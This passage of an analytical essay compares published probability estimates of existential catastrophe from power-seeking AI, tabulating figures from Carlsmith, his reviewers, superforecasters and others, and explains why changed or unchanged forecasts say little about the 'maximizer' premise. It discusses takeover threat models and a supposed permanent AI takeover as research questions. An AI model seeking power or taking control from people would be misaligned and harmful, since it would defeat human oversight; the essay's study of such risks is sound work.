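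He moved somewhat in their direction but gave no new estimate. Their written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on long-term questions. But he reasoned that if higher figures from them would have made him more worried, lower ones had to make him at least a little less worried.

### Who changed their figures, and why

Shah rejected the coherence argument in 2018. He later put his own numbers into Carlsmith's argument in the Alignment Newsletter and got 3%, then said he had probably set one number too low and the total should be more like 4%. He was more optimistic than Carlsmith about possible remedies, but called the difference between his 4% and Carlsmith's 5% tiny compared with the uncertainty. Both of Shah's figures came after his criticism of the coherence argument, so they can't show whether it changed his estimate.

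Häggström assumed more than Soares about how AI makes decisions, because the machines in his argument maximize a fixed goal. But his estimate of the probability of catastrophe was close to 10% over a hundred years, far below the figure Soares reached with the planning argument. So the people who assumed more did not always publish higher forecasts.

*My P(doom) is 17.42%* traces a change in a forum author's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe, informally called "P(doom)", to particular parts of an argument. The author had assigned probabilities to eleven claims, including that superintelligence with the wrong goals would spare humanity. These gave a risk of about 37.5%, which the author cut by a factor of about eleven, to 3.38%, to allow for bias and other factors outside the model. A year later the estimate was 17.42%, partly because some of the eleven probabilities had changed.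 Because the original allowance was so large, a change in how much people distrust their own reasoning could alter a figure like this more than any discovery about how AI makes decisions.

The table covers the estimates with a clear event and deadline. The reviewers' figures date from between April 2021 and October 2022.

| Who and when | Event and deadline | Condition | Figure | Premise about AI | Change and reason |
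|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, April 2021 and May 2022 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 | None | 5%, then above 10% | Planning | Risen, with no reason in the note |
| Soares, review | Same | None | 77%, "a bit too low" | Planning, in a weaker sense | No earlier figure given |
| Kokotajlo, review | Same | None | 65% | Carlsmith's planning argument | No earlier figure given |
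| Tarsney, review | Same | None | 3.5% | Carlsmith's planning argument | No earlier figure given |
| Thorstad, review | Same | None | 0.00002% | Carlsmith's planning argument, which he doubts | No earlier figure given |
| Shah, after April 2021 | Same | None | 3%, then about 4% | Carlsmith's planning argument | Risen, because he had set one stage too low |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | Same | None | 1% | Carlsmith's planning argument | No earlier group figure given |
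| Superforecasters, May 2023 | Existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2070 | 6% | Not specified | No earlier group figure given |
| Häggström, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years | None | Close to 10% | Maximizing a fixed goal | No earlier figure given |

Carlsmith and Shah raised their figures, but neither attributed the increase to a new view about maximizers. The table contains no pair of estimates from the same person before and after giving up the maximizer premise, so these forecasts can't show that someone weakened the premise and kept the same confidence. That pattern would best support the charge.

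An earlier and a later probability from Yudkowsky would be especially informative, because he used coherence arguments and also set out the planning version. The title of his book with Soares can't serve as the later probability, because it assumes that somebody builds superintelligence and sets no deadline. For the same reason, Soares didn't necessarily become more pessimistic between his 77% estimate and a title saying that everyone dies. The 77% allows for a 15% chance that planners won't be possible by 2070, and his review already implied a risk of about 90% if they are.

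### Different events, deadlines and reasons for change

The superforecasters' two figures in the table come from the same group in the same year, but one is six times the other because the forecasters were answering different questions. The higher figure, 6%, covers another 130 years and assumes that AGI arrives by 2070, to which they gave a 40% chance. They had not contradicted themselves or changed their minds about planning.

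Surveys often ask about a different event. In the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists gave a median 12% chance that by 2100 AI would cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Superforecasters gave about 2%. Deaths on that scale and a permanent AI takeover could each happen without the other, so these figures can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's. The medians also don't show which argument the forecasters accepted, if any. One participant, commenting on Carlsmith's account of the superforecasters' reviews, disagreed that most superforecasters in the tournament had engaged with the arguments in any depth, and remembered barely any arguing in their own subgroup.

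Even one person's answer to one question can change for reasons unrelated to the premise. Suppose somebody accepts all of Carlsmith's 2021 figures and then becomes certain that Timelines and Incentives hold, perhaps because companies have started building such systems. Their estimate rises from 5% to 10%, although they haven't changed their view of how planners behave. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith says that if someone thinks there is a small risk conditional on something likely but not certain, such as AGI arriving by a given date, they can sometimes expect to become more worried before they become less worried.

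An unchanged figure is just as hard to interpret. In the earlier illustration, someone becomes much less confident that advanced AI will be a maximizer, and their estimate of the risk from it falls from 88.5% to 43%. Suppose AI improves quickly over the same years, so they raise their probability that advanced AI will arrive by 2070 from 40% to 82%. Their forecast for 2070 stays at 35%. A critic would see someone who lost confidence in a premise without changing their forecast, even though they had halved their estimate of how dangerous advanced AI would be.

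To rule this out, forecasters would have to publish separate estimates of the chance that advanced AI arrives by a given date, the chance that it will be a maximizer, the risk from maximizers, and the risk from other planners.
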